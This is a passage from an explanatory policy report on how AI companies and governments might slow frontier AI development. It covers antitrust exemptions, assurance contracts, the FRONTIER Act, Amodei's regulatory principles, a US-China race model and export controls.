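The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from some antitrust risk. Courts must weigh a qualifying venture's benefits to competition against its harms, and if the venture has notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. The act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's other research, so companies could use it to build a testing laboratory together but not to limit what each of them trains elsewhere.

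Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In 2020 the department promised answers within a week on plans to deal with Covid-19. But a favourable answer reflects only the department's current intentions. Customers and state governments can still sue, and a later administration can change the department's position.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises to meet a threat to national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020. An administration could try to set up a similar one for AI, but only if it wanted a slowdown.

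A government rule avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law haven't agreed to anything with each other. Courts also generally protect competitors who lobby for a law together. Amodei and Altman could jointly ask Congress for a 90-day waiting period, even though arranging the same wait privately might get them prosecuted.

### The exemption in the defence bill

Congress could instead exempt the companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence policy bill. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

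The scope of an antitrust exemption matters more than whether one exists. An exemption limited to shared safety tests would mostly cover agreements that already carry fairly low antitrust risk. A compute cap or a moratorium needs a broad exemption, which also gives the largest companies the most control over the market.

With its "moat-digging" remark, the administration accused them of wanting that control. David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, had made a similar accusation the day after Amodei's essay. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He argued that the two have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He also argued that they have selfish reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack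 by their models would expose them to huge legal claims, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably.

Sacks was giving an adviser's opinion, not announcing an official decision. He is right that either company is free to slow down on its own, but even if the two are far ahead of everyone else, they are still racing each other. In the two-laboratory game, A was always free to be careful, but it lost if it was careful while B was careless.

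Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, and strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability works least well for the catastrophes that pacing is meant to prevent, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The exemption had not become law by mid-November, when the Senate was still working on the defence bill, and it's unclear whether the final version will contain an exemption.

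### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract binds nobody until a stated number of parties have signed. In the two-laboratory game, if A signs a contract to be careful and B refuses, A remains free to be careless and both get 3, as they would have anyway. If both sign and keep their word, both get 7. A laboratory that committed to being careful first, without such a contract, would risk getting 2.

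That removes the danger of going first, but each laboratory can still gain 1 by cheating after the contract takes effect. A deposit can remove this temptation. If a laboratory that cheats has a probability q of being caught and losing a deposit D, its expected loss is greater than its gain when q × D is greater than 1. If the probability of detection is one half, any deposit above 2 is enough.

Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by secretly rushing. If embedded evaluators had an 80% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $6.25 billion to deter the company. With a 20% chance, the deposit would have to exceed $25 billion. Better verification therefore makes an agreement much cheaper to guarantee.

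The number of signatures required for a contract to take effect also needs to be chosen carefully. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and still hasn't taken effect 30 years later. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it took effect within 16 months. An AI contract that required every frontier developer to sign would give the most reluctant one a veto. A contract that required only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be easier to reach, but developers outside it could catch up.

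Some developers may also put off signing because they expect the contract to fail. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposes paying signatories a small sum if too few others join, so that even these developers would do better to sign than to wait.

American courts would be a poor place to enforce a contract to slow down. They generally won't enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, and they reject penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach. A signed contract would also give September's plaintiffs the proof of agreement they seem to lack.

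An assurance contract covering evaluators or a common test would be much safer legally. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators loosely resembled such a contract, but it required no deposit. When OpenAI's programme proved much more limited than Anthropic's, OpenAI lost only some goodwill.

### The public rules on offer

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση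 μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and records that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It comes from a wider draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one above it in this table:

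| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has started training a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, and report risks from internal use |
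| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

Under the bill, a bad report from one of these assessments doesn't automatically stop a sale. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Later regulations could make repairs compulsory. The bill also uses an unusual standard under which safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster.

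The bill's strongest provision is its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding for each renewal. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it through distillation.

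An emergency order is a moratorium for one developer. In the two-laboratory game, it would deter carelessness because the careless laboratory would lose its place in the race while its rival carried on. But the government must first find that a catastrophe is imminent. It's debatable whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified, since it did little damage but might have led to something worse.

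Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day for each violation. A developer that barely qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI development, so one such fine would roughly double that. For a developer that spends ten times as much, the fine would add about a tenth, which it might accept to keep a lead. The bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders.

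The bill lets regulators raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so as algorithms improve, increasingly capable models could fall outside the law.

Amodei's five principles would give the government more power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out as follows:

1. Developers assess the risks before releasing a model, and also when they begin training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
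2. The government or a licensed outsider tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators check the developer's safety work.
4. A new, much more capable model may not help to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days.
5. The authorities can block training or deployment if a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard.

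Amodei's fifth principle differs most from the FRONTIER Act. The House bill requires officials to find an imminent danger before they can stop a model, whereas the principle would let them stop one simply because its developer had missed the standard. That suits a technology whose dangers are hard to measure, but a badly chosen standard would do more damage, because it could block a harmless model.

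| Proposal | Instrument it contains | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None of the three | Nobody with legal power | Reputation and political favour |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency moratorium on a single developer's model, supported by audits | Commerce and Justice Departments, with state attorneys general for reporting and audits | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million and possible prison for defying an order |
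| Amodei's principles | Release gate, waiting period and limits on training | Authorities that Congress would have to choose | Blocked training or release, plus any penalties Congress sets |

None of the three contains a general compute cap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, as it did over TRUSTe's privacy seals, so a company that broke the accord could still face consequences if its public promises had misled customers. That remedy punishes the deception but doesn't require anyone to slow down.

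### Congress after the elections

Democrats won the November elections and will take control of Congress in January, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) noted in reporting Amodei's principles. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Support from both parties should help, but President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the principles have also been received coolly outside Anthropic.

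Whether federal law should override state law will be one of the harder disputes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under the framework behind his essay, as of June, federal law could override state laws only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period and no routine power to block a release, so it probably wouldn't meet that condition.

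### Do such rules protect the companies already ahead?

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who objected to giving a regulator a kill switch, also objects that the rules target only frontier laboratories, which can afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker reports his view that this lets incumbents write the rules and shut newcomers out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have raised a related worry about the antitrust waiver.

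The FRONTIER Act's sponsors point to its size thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The thresholds spare nearly all start-ups the cost of complying. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 29 days. It would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, so a company doing such a run could also afford to produce a report.

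A growing challenger would eventually reach the higher tiers, where fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's spending. If a full assessment cost $50 million over three years, it would equal 0.5% of development spending for a company that has spent $10 billion and 0.05% for one that has spent $100 billion. The rule favours the larger company, but by too little to keep a serious rival out. Delay could hurt a challenger more, if the few licensed verifiers were busy with its competitors.

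Using several auditors makes it harder for one company to control approvals. Sacks claims that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, and rivals would have reason to worry if METR were the only body that could approve a model. The FRONTIER Act would license any qualified verifier that could show it was independent of the AI industry, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on barriers to entering the market.

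But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and each developer would hire its own verifier, so a developer could look for the most lenient one. The government could order a second assessment, or revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, but injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. The bill would let regulators set minimum requirements for all assessments. If these included a common pass mark, verifiers could compete without offering more lenient standards.

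Sacks also objects to an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's proposal wouldn't do that, since a company that followed every rule could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers broad immunity but gives developers none.

The incumbency objection is strongest against a broad antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies agree on a limit that suited their own models and give a newcomer no say in it. Under a statute, the newcomer could lobby Congress and challenge an order in court, although the largest companies can afford more lobbyists and lawyers.

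## Whether the United States and China could adopt the instruments

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that it would give China the lead in AI. How quickly that would happen depends on how big the American lead is and how fast China keeps advancing.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and most of the strongest are Chinese. The estimate covers only hacking and leaves out anything Chinese companies have built but not released. Amodei's estimate this autumn of 6 to 12 months is meant to cover AI in general, but it is one executive's judgement.

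If American companies slow down while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the longest delay the Americans can get before losing their lead is equal to the lead, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose the lead is six months. If the Americans drop to half speed, China draws level after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed their best models by six months. If they drop to quarter speed instead, China draws level after eight months, and the delay is again six months.

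Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A lead of 6 to 12 months provides at most one year, so any further delay would require China to slow down too. If China slowed to 80% of full speed while the United States ran at half speed, a six-month lead would last 20 months and allow 10 months of delay. A 12-month lead would allow 20 months of delay.

### When a pause would suit both states

An agreement with China would remove that limit, but critics argue that each country would do better by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a model of two states, a front-runner and a laggard. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

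In the model, each state either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so at C = 3 a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
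- Uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh the gap.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. But racing against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. At σ = 0.1, this raises a 50% chance of winning to 82%.

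Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both choose alike. It will pause beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and it will pause even beside a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. Each cell gives the values of C that lead to that outcome.

| Front-runner's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the front-runner pauses | Both pause |
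|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states can therefore sustain a joint pause once they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. Lowering W to 0.7 roughly halves the 1.6 threshold, and so does doubling the uncertainty.

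A wide lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. When the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard will join a pause only if C is at least 3.6. The laggard has little chance of winning by being careful, so it gives up more by not taking risks.

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues based that figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously. If racing brought the same gain in speed at only a 5% risk, level states would need a C of 6.8 instead of 1.6. The model also makes a joint pause very attractive, because pausing together removes all danger and one of the states still gets superintelligence in the end. A real moratorium might run for years and leave the danger much as it was. Both states in the model also consider a catastrophe equally bad, which may be its least realistic assumption.

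Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In November 2026 he called "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's name for AI, "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". In the model's terms, he puts W near 1 and C close to zero. In the model, a state with those beliefs races.

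### Pace at home, limit together, or refuse

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." Controls that slow China let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead, so his plan can begin without Beijing's consent. But when the lead runs out, American companies would have to speed up again or accept second place. The plan's final step also requires China's cooperation, and China has little reason to help with a plan designed to keep it behind.

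The people who have drafted treaties, such as Miotti and the MIRI researchers, don't think a lead of months can provide enough time. They want limits that apply to both countries, with inspectors to check them. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years, this is the only one of the three positions that could provide that much time. It is also the most demanding, because each government has to believe that the danger outweighs the prize and then let foreigners inspect its data centres.

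The Trump administration refuses limits on the pace of AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The argument for this position is about security as well as commerce. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. A limit that China could secretly break would weaken that defence. But the administration doesn't reject every kind of joint rule. The day after he met Xi, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards.

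### Threatening to sabotage the other side

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a way to restrain a rival without its agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argued that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation would deter every state from trying. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually bomb data centres. They named the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought something like it already existed.

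Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because it could restrain even a government that has no fear of losing control of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if two evenly matched states without that fear (C = 0) are in a winner-takes-all race, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each, and racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.69. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, a 28% chance of success is enough to make racing worse than pausing.

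Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if the state making the threat can tell whether its rival is racing or pausing, because a rival that expects sabotage either way has no reason to pause. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this is hard to observe. A new algorithm can bring a state much closer to superintelligence without any change visible to satellites, and an ordinary commercial data centre can look threatening.

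Escalation is a worse problem. To stop a rival's AI project by force, a government would have to strike first, on ambiguous evidence, at buildings inside a nuclear-armed country, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an unmistakable attack. Covert cyberattacks are less provocative, but they probably delay a project by weeks or months and have to be repeated, while the victim learns to protect or hide its computers. The threat of sabotage may make both governments more cautious, but it would be a dangerous substitute for an agreement.

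### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held this year's first official dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A day later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other.

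The two governments describe the agreement in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
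| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying it "respects the US side's wording".

China supports talks on AI but opposes American export policy. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. On 16 November, spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive blocs around it (China News Service). At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua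 report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These are serious statements about risk, but none includes an offer to cap, pause or gate anything.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that both presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the new understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, not the pace of AI development.

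United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but whether it took place is unclear. The presidents discussed AI at a summit on 19 November, but a summit lasting a few hours cannot replace a working session between officials.

The incident channel won't be ready to use until both sides agree on what counts as an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then must agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that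 shuts down a hospital.

The channel could support a coordination instrument, but it is not one itself because it does not change what either country gains by hurrying. A moratorium triggered by an incident requires a way for the other side to learn of the incident. When a hospital loses power, its government also needs to know quickly whether the country is under attack.

### What each instrument would require

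Of the three instruments, a common safety test requires the least from the United States and China. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring them most of the way to shared testing methods, but they would still be far from agreeing on a pass mark.

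China would also find a release gate easier to enforce than the United States would, because Chinese officials already have the power to keep a model off the market, which American officials do not routinely have. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 calls for models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, though many of those questions are about politics and no American government would adopt them.

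Each government could run the agreed tests on its own companies' models and send the other the results. Some tests would be fairly safe to share, such as tests of whether an agent stays within its authorised target. Tests of weapons knowledge are more sensitive, since the questions reveal what the examiner knows. Either government could send false results. American testers could check China's results for its open-weight models by downloading the models and rerunning the tests, but Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

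For a moratorium to work, each country must be able to see that the other is complying. A joint halt to releases would need no inspectors, since releases are public, but it would leave both countries free to race internally. It would also be a large concession for Chinese companies, many of which attract users by publishing their models. Verifying a ban on training, or a waiting period, would require people inside the laboratories. Embedded domestic evaluators could do this, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust METR's report on Anthropic, or the US government a Chinese evaluator's report on DeepSeek. Mixed teams might satisfy both governments, but they would let a rival's nationals see valuable research.

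A compute cap requires the most intrusive checks, because inspectors must know where the chips are and what they have been computing. The September texts include no such checks, and the two governments haven't said how they would verify even a short promise about military decisions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He adds that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it still has a reason to race. A joint cap seems unachievable for now, but a small set of common tests might be possible within a year or so.

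### Export controls and a joint cap

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

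Export controls help a joint compute cap in some ways. The licences and location checks that enforce them could become the start of an international register of chips, and the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

But they make it harder to agree on how many chips each side may have. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has ten million advanced chips and China has two million. A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent, much as the naval ratio did Japan's. An equal cap of ten million would stop American growth at once but let China's stock grow fivefold. An equal cap of four million would make the Americans switch off more than half of their chips. Each option looks unfair to one side, and a wider gap makes it look more unfair. In the moratorium model, a wider gap also makes agreement harder, because a laggard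 that is far behind has to fear a catastrophe more before it will join a pause.

Export controls also push China to make chips in factories where no outsider counts them. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy, because they are building up their own supply. He thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind, though he has a political interest in saying so. Trump acknowledges that China will develop its own chips if it can't buy American ones. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner has records and Malaysian inspectors can inspect the site. If the company moves that work to Chinese chips at home, outsiders lose both sources of information.

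Export controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to slow down jointly with China, unless Washington is willing to negotiate over them. Their bargaining value will fall each year as Chinese chips improve. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Neither has proposed exchanging chips for inspections. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks to Xi in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting did not mention them either.
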